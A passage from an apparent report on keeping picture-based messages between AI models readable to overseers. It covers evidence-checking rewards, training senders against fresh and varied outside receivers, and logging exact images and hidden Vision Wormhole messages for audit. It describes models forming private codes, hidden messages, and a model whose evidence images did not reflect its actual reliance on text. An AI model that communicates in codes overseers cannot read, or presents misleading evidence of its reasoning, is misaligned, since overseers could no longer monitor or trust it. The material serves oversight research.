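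The researchers blame a reward that encouraged models to include pictures, whether or not they were useful. Their alternative gives a bonus only if a separate model can answer the question from the enlarged parts alone, and a larger bonus for smaller parts. If smaller parts didn't earn more, the model could pass on the whole picture. After training, the enlarged parts were enough to answer the question 76 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the model theirs was based on.

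Replacing the parts with wrong ones still lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points. The new model's pictures had become much better evidence for a reader, but the model itself still relied mainly on text. A similar reward might keep a sender's pictures understandable to outsiders, but it would require running a second large model throughout training.

### Regular play with fresh outsiders

A pair can shorten its drawings because each partner remembers the earlier ones. If the sender regularly had to communicate with a receiver that had never seen its pictures, private abbreviations would fail and the sender would lose its reward. Vanderplaetse and colleagues used a mild form of this approach, training 10 speakers and 10 listeners together so that no pair would adapt too closely to each other.

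A fixed group can still develop its own code, so the outsiders have to be new each time. They also have to be varied, because fresh copies of one model would all respond to a red heart as Claude did, and the sender could keep using the heart without learning to communicate with anyone else. Using models from different developers, with occasional checks by people, would make this less likely.

How well an outsider understands a code at first sight is a better test of readability than how quickly it learns the code. *Emergent Communication for Rules Reasoning* measures how fast and how well new listeners learn a language, which helps judge whether a code could spread. But a code can be easy to learn without being readable, since newcomers to GlossoGen learned languages that people couldn't read.

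Regular play with new outsiders makes communication less efficient, because the sender has to keep drawing the whole ship when three stripes would be enough for its partner. This safeguard is also still only a proposal for pretrained models that exchange pictures.

### Keeping the images as received

For all of these checks, the log should contain the exact file that reached the receiver, not a compressed copy, and the versions of both models. Signs can drift, as they did in Spiegel and colleagues' game, so a reading that was correct one month might be wrong the next.

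Vision Wormhole uses the same dummy picture every time, so the log for a system like it has to include the hidden messages themselves. A million messages would take up about 2.1 terabytes at the size Wu and Zhu give. Their compressed version would need only 16 gigabytes, but it might discard details an auditor is looking for.

Such logs also need protection. Gazzaev and colleagues warn that internal states can contain sensitive information even when people can't read them. An auditor who learns to decode the messages may therefore uncover private data.
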